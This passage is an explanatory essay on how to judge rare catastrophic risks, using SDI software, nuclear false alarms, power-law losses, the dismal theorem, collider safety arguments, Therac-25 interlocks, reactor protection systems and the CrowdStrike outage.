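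Suppose an operator can switch on a system that earns $10 million a year for two years. There is a 20% chance it has a fault that will do $75 million of damage in the second year. If the operator waits a year, a study will show whether the fault exists.

| Choice | Result if there is no fault (80%) | Result if there is a fault (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on now, with no way to switch off | $20 million | −$55 million | $5 million |
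| Wait a year, then switch on only if there is no fault | $10 million | 0 | $8 million |
| Switch on now, and switch off after a year if the study finds a fault | $20 million | $10 million | $18 million |

Switching the system on at once earns $5 million on average. But if the step is irreversible, waiting is better, even though it gives up a year's income. If the operator can switch the system off in time, there is no reason to wait.

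Waiting has value here only because of the study. Without it, switching on in the second year would lose $5 million on average, so never starting would be better. If the study missed more than about 23% of such faults, switching on at once would be better than waiting for the result. If the fault could be found only by running the system, the operator would learn nothing by waiting a year.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. A hospital that waits another year for a safer radiotherapy machine may lose patients whom the existing one would have saved. The argument supports whichever choice keeps more options open, which is sometimes to go ahead.

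### Software that had to work the first time

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), studied how satellites and ground-based rockets could destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Software would have to track the missiles, distinguish warheads from decoys and assign weapons to targets. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft, joined a panel advising the programme on computing. He resigned in June 1985 and submitted eight essays explaining why nobody could trust that software.

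Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, pointed out that the designers of a missile defense system could not know for certain how enemy warheads and decoys would behave, or which of their own computers and communication links would survive an attack. They could not test the system under realistic conditions before using it, and there would be no time to repair it during a war.

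Other military software had become reliable through repairs in the field. Helicopters took programmers to Navy ships, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. Parnas thought that without the chance to make such repairs, nobody could ever be confident that the missile defence would work. In his view, the software might have worked, but no evidence available before a war could have shown that it would.

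The rest of the panel published its own conclusions as the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). The study agreed that the software would contain errors and that only a war could test the whole system. But it pointed out that the same was true of America's nuclear missiles, which the military trusted. A fault in one missile does not usually make another fail, so if 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners can expect roughly the same proportion to do so in an attack. The United States also had several kinds of nuclear forces, so one Soviet countermeasure would not defeat them all.

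The panel wanted a missile defence with similar properties. Groups of satellites would make most decisions separately, so testing a few groups would indicate how the whole system would perform. In some cases the tight coordination that contractors had proposed improved performance by only about 20%, while making the system much harder to test. The panel also suggested feeding simulated attacks into the system after deployment. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* likewise argued that many small computers with separate software would be less vulnerable to catastrophic failure than one central system.

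This answers Parnas's worry about complexity well, but his worry about the enemy less well. If every group of satellites ran the same program, a decoy that fooled one group could fool them all, and if the Soviet Union had kept that decoy secret, no test would have included it. The panel's comparison with offensive missiles is weaker here because a missile silo cannot change its behaviour on the day of the attack.

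The computer scientist John McCarthy objected in a draft reply, *Computing for SDI* (1985), that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. That is correct, but proving that the system would stop an attack would require an accurate description of the attack, which Parnas said nobody would have.

Congress asked its research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, to examine the dispute, and Parnas and Charles Seitz of the Eastport group served on the advisory panel. The agency's *SDI* (1988) concluded that there was a "significant probability" of catastrophic failure the first time the system was used in a real war. It counted a loss of at least 90% of performance as catastrophic. It gave no figure for the probability but considered it large enough to take seriously. Existing large systems, such as the long-distance telephone network, had become highly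 dependable only after long use and many changes.

SDI officials replied that adequate testing would be possible. They added that the military had deployed the Minuteman nuclear missile and the Aegis ship defence system without testing either completely. Those examples show that the military will accept a system it has not fully tested, but not that the system would work.

The disagreement was partly about what the defence was for. To make nuclear weapons obsolete, it would have had to stop nearly every missile, and Americans would have needed great confidence that it could. The Eastport group expected the first versions only to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed, which a defence with a fair chance of failing could still do. If the United States kept its other forces, a failed defence would leave it little worse off than having none, but the failure would be far worse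 if it had given up those forces because it trusted the defence. The United States never built the system, so nobody found out how well it would have worked.

### Learning from false alarms

Missile warning systems must also avoid an irreversible failure, a nuclear war started by mistake. But they run every day, so engineers can learn from errors that somebody catches in time.

The American system had several stages at which people could catch an error. Duty officers at the command posts first discussed unusual data in a "missile display conference". If a threat seemed possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior officers. A "missile attack conference" would bring in the president. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), gives the number of conferences of each type between January 1979 and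 June 1980.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 3,703 |
| Missile display conferences about a possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 4 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 |

Two of the four threat assessment conferences followed errors inside the warning system. On 9 November 1979, data simulating a Soviet attack got into the live computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that ran the system. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. The GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, says that NORAD then installed a separate $16 million test facility so that engineers no longer had to test software on the live system. James Hartinger, NORAD's commander,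 wrote that tests had not reproduced the exact error but that NORAD had added strict safeguards anyway.

On 3 June 1980, the displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the command posts by sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos. Officers soon concluded that the warning was false, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Three days later, the error recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the crews started their engines again.

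Besides replacing the chip, engineers changed the line-check messages so that they no longer contained missile counts, and added software to check that each outgoing message matched the original data. NORAD also got a display of what it was sending to the other command posts, which it could not see before. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. These changes guarded against many faults that could have produced a similar false warning, and people learned they were needed from a false alarm rather than a nuclear war.

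On 26 September 1983, when relations with the West were very tense, the Soviet warning system raised a false alarm. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) tells the story of Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in charge of a warning centre near Moscow that night. The computer reported one American missile launch and then four more. According to Physics Today, Petrov judged the warning false because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the satellite warning system, and ground radar showed nothing unusual.

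Petrov's main reason would not have helped in every false alarm. In one American incident, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and eventually told him that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling the president when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980.

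Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly judged the data and prevented any step that could not be undone. In testimony five years later, the GAO said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". They agreed that the computers had produced false warnings. The danger of such warnings depends on how reliably people will catch them, which is much harder to estimate than how often the equipment fails.

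The counts in the table set only a weak limit on how often a possible threat would lead to a missile attack conference. None of the 147 possible threats did, so the earlier rule for clean records gives 95% confidence that no more than about 2% of such events would. At about 100 events a year, that still allows about two conferences a year. The calculation also assumes that future events will resemble past ones. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officers might have reacted more dangerously if the false alarms had come during a political crisis or at the same time as a Soviet missile test.

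Engineers can learn from near misses only if somebody records and investigates them. NORAD estimated that its equipment produced false information two or three times a year, but kept no records of these incidents before June 1980. People can also get used to false alarms. After the 1979 incident, Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, complained of "complacency" about them. Sagan argues that officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes when they should have questioned how they had designed and run the system. The GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reported in 1985 that false events were still occurring after the repairs.

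A false warning was only a near miss because people and separate sensors stood between the computers and the weapons. If the computers had been able to launch missiles on their own, the first convincing error could have started a war. The missile defence that Parnas criticised would have left people little time to intervene, because a missile's boost phase, when it is easiest to detect and destroy, lasts only a few minutes.

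## If losses have no ceiling, can any failure probability be low enough?

Nobody could undo a nuclear war started by mistake, but it could kill no more people than are alive. When a loss has a limit like this, some probability of failure is always low enough. The usual test is the expected loss:

expected loss = probability of failure × average loss if it happens

Suppose a disaster could kill at most 8 billion people, and society will accept an average of one death a year from it. A probability of one in 8 billion a year is then low enough, though that is an extremely strict target. But if the average loss per failure is infinite, no probability above zero is low enough, because multiplying it by infinity still gives infinity.

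### How an average can be infinite

An average can be infinite even if every individual loss is finite. Suppose each failure kills at least one person, and the chance that it kills more than *x* people is:

x^(−a)

Statisticians call this pattern a power law. The larger its exponent *a*, the rarer large losses are. If *a* is 2, one failure in a million kills more than 1,000 people. If *a* is 1, one in a thousand does, and if *a* is 0.5, about one in 32 does.

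The average number of deaths comes from adding up the chances of exceeding each size:

average = 1 + ∫ x^(−a) dx, from x = 1 upwards

If *a* is above 1, the average is a/(a − 1). If *a* is 1 or less, the average is infinite. When *a* is exactly 1, for example, the range from 1 to 10 deaths adds 2.3 to the average, the range from 10 to 100 adds another 2.3, and each further tenfold range does the same.

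An infinite expected loss stays infinite even if failures become a thousand times rarer. This is partly a weakness of expected loss as a test, because a system that fails every day gets the same result as one that fails once in a trillion years.

Any ceiling on the loss makes the average finite, but its size then depends on both the ceiling and the exponent.

| Exponent *a* | Average deaths per failure, no ceiling | Ceiling of 8 billion | Ceiling a million times higher |
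|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 | Infinite | 24 | 38 |
| 0.5 | Infinite | 179,000 | 179 million |

In the bottom row, about one failure in 89,000 reaches the ceiling of 8 billion, and those failures account for half the average. Raising the ceiling a millionfold therefore raises the average a thousandfold. In the top row, the ceiling makes almost no difference to the average.

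These averages can be used to set targets for how rarely a system must fail. With a ceiling of 8 billion deaths, a system in the bottom row that fails once in a trillion hours causes the same expected deaths per hour as an airliner with 179 people on board that crashes once in a billion hours. With the same ceiling and an exponent of 1, a system could fail once in about 130 million hours and still match the airliner. Choosing between these targets requires knowing how often failures turn into enormous disasters, but few or no such disasters may have happened yet.

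### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that this kind of ignorance can itself produce an infinite expected loss. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he considers how much people should give up now to protect a future in which global warming may have made everyone far poorer.

Weitzman's argument starts with a forecast of how much consumption will grow or shrink. Suppose the outcomes follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which very large falls are extremely rare. If forecasters know how wide the curve is, the expected loss is finite. But they have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and it may be greater than they think. Allowing for this uncertainty changes the forecast to a Student's t distribution, in which the chance of a very large fall follows a power law.

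Weitzman then considers how much an extra unit of consumption is worth to people who have lost nearly everything. Let *y* be the size of the fall, measured as a logarithm. In his model, the value of an extra unit grows as e^(ηy), where η measures how strongly people dislike risk. The chance of such a fall shrinks only as y^(−m), where *m* is larger when forecasters have more data. Their product is:

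e^(ηy) × y^(−m)

The exponential eventually outgrows any power of *y*, so the average over all possible falls is infinite. More data raises *m*, so the exponential overtakes at a larger *y*, but the average stays infinite for any finite amount of data. Weitzman called this result a "dismal theorem".

Weitzman did not think society should pay an infinite price. He made the price finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he tied to λ, a number for how much a society values its own survival. If λ is 100, the society would give up about 0.1% of its consumption to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of its destruction. A λ of 100 is roughly how people value their own lives, and Weitzman thought it should be much higher for a whole civilisation.

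The answer then depends largely on λ, and nobody has a good way to choose its value. Weitzman gives the example of a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. His formula justifies giving up 33% of all consumption to prevent it if λ is 100, 83% if λ is 1,000, and 98% if λ is 10,000.

Weitzman thought the theorem might also apply to a few other dangers, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". He considered climate change the most worrying.

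### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) and *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. One condition is that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. A society that accepted this would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy the world, even if the chance of an impact were one in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks when removing them is extremely expensive.

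The other condition is that large losses are common enough. In Nordhaus's simplified version, a power law makes the result infinite only if people's risk aversion, on the scale economists use, is at least one more than the exponent.

Nordhaus looked for evidence in the economic records of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. For ten-year periods in which output per person fell by at least about 15%, the exponent was about 4.2. For falls of more than 70%, it was about 2.4. Even with the lower exponent, the theorem would apply only if dislike of risk were at least 3.4, and Weitzman assumed 2. Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet shown that the theorem's conditions hold in practice.

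These records are weak evidence about a global catastrophe, because a country whose economy collapses can still trade with others and receive aid. The figure for the worst falls also has a margin of error of 0.75 either way. Nordhaus says this margin is too small because his ten-year periods overlap.

Weitzman had already conceded, in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), that nobody would pay an infinite amount. He argued that the infinity can be removed in many ways, each giving a different answer. He wanted economists to keep calculating, but to tell governments how much the results depend on guesses about extremes. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus found no universal rule for when weighing costs against benefits is appropriate.

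Both economists therefore accept that some probability is low enough in practice. They disagree about whether anyone can calculate it.

### Forbidding any risk of ruin

Another response is to abandon the calculation and forbid any technology that might destroy everything. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) propose a strict rule in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. If an action might cause severe harm to the public worldwide, nobody should take it without near-certainty that it is safe, and those who want to take it must supply the evidence.

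"The Precautionary Principle" limits its rule to harm that is irreversible and can spread through a whole system. The rule doesn't cover crossing the road, because people who cross risk their own lives but their mistakes don't spread to everyone else. It also excludes small-scale nuclear power, because its accidents are local and well studied. The paper applies the rule to genetically modified crops because they can breed with wild plants and people eat them all over the world.

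They argue partly that repeated small risks of ruin add up to certain ruin. As explained earlier, this is true only if the risks do not shrink fast enough. They also argue that total destruction lasts forever, so it should count as an infinite harm. On this view, any probability of it above zero outweighs every benefit, because benefits are finite.

*Nassim Taleb ducks out of debate on GMO safety* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2016) objects that the paper assumes modified crops could cause ruin and then "trivially" predicts an apocalypse. It adds that a ban would deny people benefits already known to be significant. *Nassim Taleb's Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped "GMO" pseudo-category* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015) disputes that genetically modified organisms are a meaningful category.

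The first objection concerns the step on which everything else depends. Weitzman also considered modified crops and, from much the same evidence, reached the opposite conclusion to Taleb and colleagues. Countless combinations of genes have arisen in nature over millions of years, so he thought it implausible that plants bred to suit people would outcompete wild ones. Taleb and colleagues think the same history shows that only slow, local changes are safe. Treating ruin as infinitely bad does not help settle who is right.

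Taleb and colleagues do not apply their own arithmetic consistently either. In practice, they also treat some probabilities of ruin as low enough, writing that a rise from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ is "not quite worrisome". If ruin were infinitely bad, both probabilities would be intolerable.

### When refusing is also dangerous

The rule is hardest to apply when refusing a technology could also end in ruin. Suppose an asteroid has a 1% chance of hitting the Earth and killing everyone. Engineers can deflect it, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that a software fault will steer it into the Earth instead. If extinction is infinitely bad, both choices have an infinite expected loss, so we cannot rank them by expected loss. Yet deflecting the asteroid is plainly better, because it makes extinction 10,000 times less likely.

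A better rule for such cases is to choose the option with the lowest probability of ruin. Under this rule, reducing a failure rate matters again, even if the loss has no ceiling. The rule still needs a limit, or society would spend everything it has to reduce a tiny risk slightly.

Taleb and colleagues reject the argument that the world needs genetically modified crops to prevent famine, comparing it to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. The comparison works if refusing the crops leads only to a limited loss that people could avoid in other ways, but not if refusal carries a comparable risk of ruin. They also advise removing the source of a danger instead of adding a new technology to fight it, which is impossible for a danger such as an asteroid. Weitzman raised the same difficulty about climate change, since proposed remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering may have extreme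 risks of their own.

A claim that refusing a technology is dangerous needs as much evidence as a claim that the technology itself is dangerous. Otherwise, anyone could justify any project by imagining a disaster it might prevent.

### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Pascal's mugging is a philosophical thought experiment about such imagined disasters. An unarmed stranger says he will use magical powers to kill a vast number of people unless you give him your wallet. You think he is almost certainly lying. But if you decide by multiplying the probability that he is telling the truth by the number of deaths, he can always name a number large enough to make you hand it over.

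Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the problem does not come only from using expected loss as the test. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1% of its current value. Each swap looks worth making. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

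Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain outcomes has one of three unattractive consequences. Under a "reckless" theory, it is better to give up any certain benefit for a chance, however tiny, of a large enough one. Under a "timid" theory, it is sometimes worse to accept a slightly lower probability of a prize, however much larger the prize becomes. Under the third kind of theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

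The same argument works for losses. We can start with one certain death, then repeatedly multiply the number of deaths by ten and lower the probability by 0.1%. If every step makes things worse, a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of killing 10^50,000 people is worse than one certain death. On a reckless theory, this conclusion holds, and any probability, however low, is unacceptable if the loss is large enough. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, calls the willingness to make sacrifices for such tiny chances "fanaticism". On a timid theory, the badness of extra deaths levels off, so some probability is low enough to be acceptable however many people would die.

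If the total badness of deaths levels off towards a limit, each further death matters less, so the importance of saving a million people may depend on how many have died in some distant place that nobody can affect. Beckstead and Thomas find this dependence implausible, and they are especially sceptical that the badness of suffering has a limit.

Ignoring every probability below some threshold also avoids recklessness, but the answer then depends on how people group the risks. Suppose the threshold is one in a million a year. A company that runs 10,000 systems, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a disaster in a year, could ignore the risk from each one, although the combined risk is about one in a thousand a year.

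The paradox arises only if losses can keep growing. With a ceiling of 8 billion deaths, the sequence has only nine full steps. It ends with a billion deaths at a probability of about 99%, which is obviously worse than one certain death.

Some warnings about enormous losses don't involve tiny probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) rejects the comparison between AI risk and Pascal's mugging because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". Those claims may be wrong, but a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people has an expected loss of 80 million deaths, which is serious even without a theory of infinities.

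### Is human extinction an unbounded loss?

If only people alive at the time count, the loss from extinction has a ceiling of about 8 billion deaths. Many people think the loss would also include the future generations who would never live. If 10 billion people were born every century for the next million years, that would be 100 trillion people, 12,500 times as many as are alive now.

This is still a finite number. Total destruction lasts forever, as Taleb and colleagues point out, but the loss is infinite only if what it destroys would otherwise have lasted forever or had infinite value. Stars burn out and species die off, so it is reasonable to assume that humanity's future is finite. But anyone who assigns even a small probability to an infinitely long and valuable future gets an infinite expected loss again.

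Extinction is therefore "unbounded" in the looser sense that nobody can give a confident upper limit for the loss, but its expected loss need not be infinite, as the strict sense requires. If the loss is finite, however large, some probability of it can be acceptable. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, the acceptable probability of extinction is about one in 8 million when only the living count, and one in 100 billion when the 100 trillion future people count as well.

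### What a claim of one in a billion is worth

Demonstrating such a probability runs into another difficulty, because the argument for it may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this in a formula. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the safety argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if its reasoning is correct. Suppose that figure is one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the reasoning is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. Then:

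P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The real risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. A stricter claim would barely change that risk, as with the certified system that assessors were 99% sure about.

Ord and colleagues think a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is optimistic. They cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if papers in every journal received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers don't need to be retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of cases, although patients' lives may depend on it. Experts also leave things out of their models. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

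Their main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Some people worried that an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet. A 1999 analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere.

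The case for safety did contain a mistake. It relied partly on the fact that planets and stars had survived similar collisions with cosmic rays. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can exist only on a planet that has survived, so they would find their own planet intact even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this effect and put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year.

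Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would create dangerous black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. His safety analysis with Steven Giddings gave no figure but made three arguments. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that stopped inside the Earth, which has survived. If they could also lose their charge, either they would grow too slowly to matter, or similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

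Ord and colleagues asked how reliable that analysis would have to be. They counted only the 6.5 billion people then alive and supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. The second part of the formula then has to satisfy:

P(X | not A) × P(not A) < 1,000 / 6,500,000,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

"Probing the Improbable" argues that even if the chance of a serious flaw in the Large Hadron Collider's safety argument was only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15% for the risk to be acceptable. In the paper's view, nobody had justified so low a figure, and the safety report should not be the final word. The collider went ahead and the Earth survived, but a disaster would have left nobody to record it.

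Their demand for a justification is fair, although 0.15% may be less ambitious than it sounds. A flaw in an argument for safety does not usually create a danger. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the earlier argument, their limit on the risk was 2,000 times lower than the original one. All three safety arguments would also have to be wrong for a black hole to be dangerous. If each independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. But they rely on some of the same physics, so they may share mistakes, much as separately written programs do.

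Some critics objected that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no known way for a pencil to do so, and that holding on to it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. The risks do not cancel when one choice could plausibly cause the disaster and the alternative carries no matching danger.

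Counting future generations makes the requirement much harder to meet. With 100 trillion lives at stake and the same limit of 1,000 expected deaths, a one-in-10,000 chance of a flawed argument is acceptable only if the chance of disaster given a flaw is below one in ten million. Engineers cannot meet this limit by lowering the failure rate that the argument predicts, because it applies when the argument is wrong. They need safeguards that limit the damage even then.

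## Can the damage be limited when the failure rate cannot be lowered further?

Engineers can also reduce expected loss by making failures smaller or reversible. Suppose a failure would kill 200 people, and the target is one failure in a billion hours. If a safeguard limits the deaths to two per failure, a system that fails once in ten million hours causes no more expected deaths per hour than the original target allows. By the earlier rule for clean records, the failure-free running needed for 95% confidence that the system meets its target drops from 3 billion hours to 30 million.

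Capping the damage matters most when rare failures are enormous. The table shows how rarely a system must fail to match the expected deaths per hour of an airliner that carries 179 people and crashes once in a billion hours. It uses two of the power laws from the discussion of losses with no upper limit.

| Most deaths one failure can cause | Hours per failure if *a* = 0.5 | Hours per failure if *a* = 1 |
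|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | 130 million |
| 1 million | 11 billion | 83 million |
| 1,000 | 350 million | 44 million |
| 10 | 30 million | 18 million |

With a cap of 1,000 deaths, the system can fail nearly 2,900 times as often if *a* is 0.5, but only three times as often if *a* is 1.

These figures assume that the cap always holds. If *a* is 0.5 and a cap of 1,000 deaths gives way in one failure out of 1,000, the average number of deaths per failure is:

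0.999 × 62 + 0.001 × 179,000 ≈ 241

That is about four times the average with a perfect cap, but only about 1/740 of the average with no cap. If the uncapped average is infinite, any chance that the cap fails makes the overall average infinite too. The cap still makes an uncapped disaster 1,000 times rarer, so it is worth having under a rule that minimises the probability of ruin.

### Physical interlocks

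The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it used an electron beam about 100 times as strong, with a target and a filter in the beam's path. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into place. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient would get a huge overdose.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that worked independently of the computer. As Leveson explains in *Medical Devices*, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), replaced many of these with software checks in the Therac-25. AECL installed only 11 of the machines, and between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave six people massive overdoses.

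In one accident, in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation, so she continued the treatment. Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. He died five months later. In its safety analysis, AECL had put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. AECL did not justify the figure, and its analysis left out software faults.

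The Therac-20 had the same software fault as the Therac-25, but its interlocks prevented any injuries. They also kept the fault hidden until after the Therac-25 accidents. An interlock that works unnoticed can make faulty software look safe enough to run without it, so engineers should record each time it acts and investigate why.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided that correcting the Therac-25's software was not enough. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the FDA required a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that cut off the beam after a single pulse if the radiation was too strong. An FDA official later wrote that the agency could not be certain that every dangerous software problem was gone, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophes.

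Designers can sometimes remove a hazard. A machine that makes only X-rays can keep its filter permanently in the beam, though the hospital then needs a second machine for electron treatment.

An interlock works only against dangers that engineers can detect physically, such as a turntable in the wrong position. It must also be independent of the software. Leveson and Turner warned that software often controlled the hardware interlocks still in use, and Leveson repeated the warning in *The Therac-25*, 30 years after the accidents.

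Leveson and Turner advise treating software as one component of the machine and designing the whole so that a single software error cannot cause a catastrophe. If software error were the sole cause of the accidents, they argue, the only ways to prevent more would be to write perfect software or to use none. They call both conclusions "overly pessimistic".

### Stopping safely

Switching off a radiotherapy beam protects the patient because a short interruption in treatment usually does little harm. With the beam off, the machine is in a safe state, a condition in which a system can remain without danger. A train's safe state is usually standing still, so railway engineers design signals to turn red and brakes to come on when equipment fails.

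If a train's computer fails once in 10,000 hours, and separate equipment detects 99.9% of those failures and stops the train, a dangerous failure happens once in 10 million hours. Engineers then have to demonstrate the computer's failure rate and the equipment's detection rate, which are both much less extreme than a failure rate of one in 10 million hours. But the equipment may miss a failure if the computer still appears to work normally, such as when it wrongly shows the track ahead as clear.

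An aircraft in flight has no such state. If its main flight computers fail, a backup has to fly it until it lands. If that takes three hours and the backup fails once in 100,000 hours, the backup has about a three in 100,000 chance of failing before landing.

Even for a train, stopping is not always safe, since a train on fire in a tunnel may need to keep moving. Engineers therefore have to check that the state they designated as safe is safe in the emergencies that would trigger it.

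### A simple separate protection system

A reactor's safe state is shut down and cooled, and Sizewell B has two systems for reaching it. According to *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of an official British study group, the computer-based primary system was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system, which used fixed circuits instead of software, was allowed to fail on at most one in 10,000. Multiplying these gives the one in ten million required of the two systems together.

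Dividing the requirement made it possible to test the software. Each simulated demand took about five minutes, so the 4,600 failure-free demands needed for 99% confidence in the primary system's figure would take 16 days on one simulator. Showing that the software alone would fail no more than once in ten million demands would take about 440 years.

The primary system ran identical copies of its software in four channels, which protected the reactor against a broken component but not against a software fault. British regulators still expect a system of a different kind in such cases. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), treats one failure in 10,000 demands as the lowest failure rate that anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system. Where the most important safety functions need two different systems, at least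 one should not be computer-based. The British version of the EPR also gained an extra system, and ONR required a demonstration that it was different enough from the computer-based ones.

Even systems as different as these can fail from a common cause, so multiplying their failure probabilities may underestimate the chance that they fail together. In *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system* (1992), Daly and Orme report that common-cause failures, not random breakdowns, limited the reliability that engineers could claim for each system.

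The secondary system also covered fewer faults. A minister told Parliament that the computer would protect against all reactor faults, but the secondary system only against the "less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989). The reactor therefore relied on the software alone in the rarest emergencies. If such an emergency arises once in 10,000 years and the software fails on one demand in 1,000, the reactor goes unprotected once in ten million years. If an emergency arises every year, both systems are needed to keep unprotected emergencies that rare.

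### Releasing in stages

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a new data file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. The Hacker News (2024) reports that millions of them crashed. The file used 21 values, but Falcon supplied only 20, so Falcon tried to read memory beyond the end of the list.

CrowdStrike normally released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the faulty file was a different kind of update that skipped these stages. A bug in the separate program that checked the file let it pass. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, the company had relied on that check, on tests from March and on earlier files that had caused no trouble.

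The failure was widespread because the affected computers ran identical software. Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file and were unaffected, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. Most of the affected computers could be recovered, and CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the Windows installations were back online by 29 July. The company's remedies included releasing such files to successively larger groups, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* (2024).

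Suppose a company updates software on 10 million computers and sends each update to 10,000 of them first. If an update crashes every computer that receives it, testing it on the first group limits the damage to 10,000 computers, so 1,000 such updates would cause as many crashes as one sent to every computer at once. If an update crashes one computer in 100,000, the company has only about a 10% chance of seeing a crash in the first group, but the update would crash only about 100 computers in total.

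Releasing software to a small first group of computers may not reveal a fault that would crash every computer but appears only on a particular date, or one that affects a type of computer not in the group. If the first group runs without failures, its record supports a larger release, much as an aircraft fleet's record supports expanding the fleet.

Staged release also fails if the harm can spread beyond the first group by itself. If a malicious program starts on one computer and the number infected doubles every ten minutes, it reaches 64 computers in an hour and nearly 17 million in four hours. A team could contain it by stopping it within an hour, but half a day would be too late.

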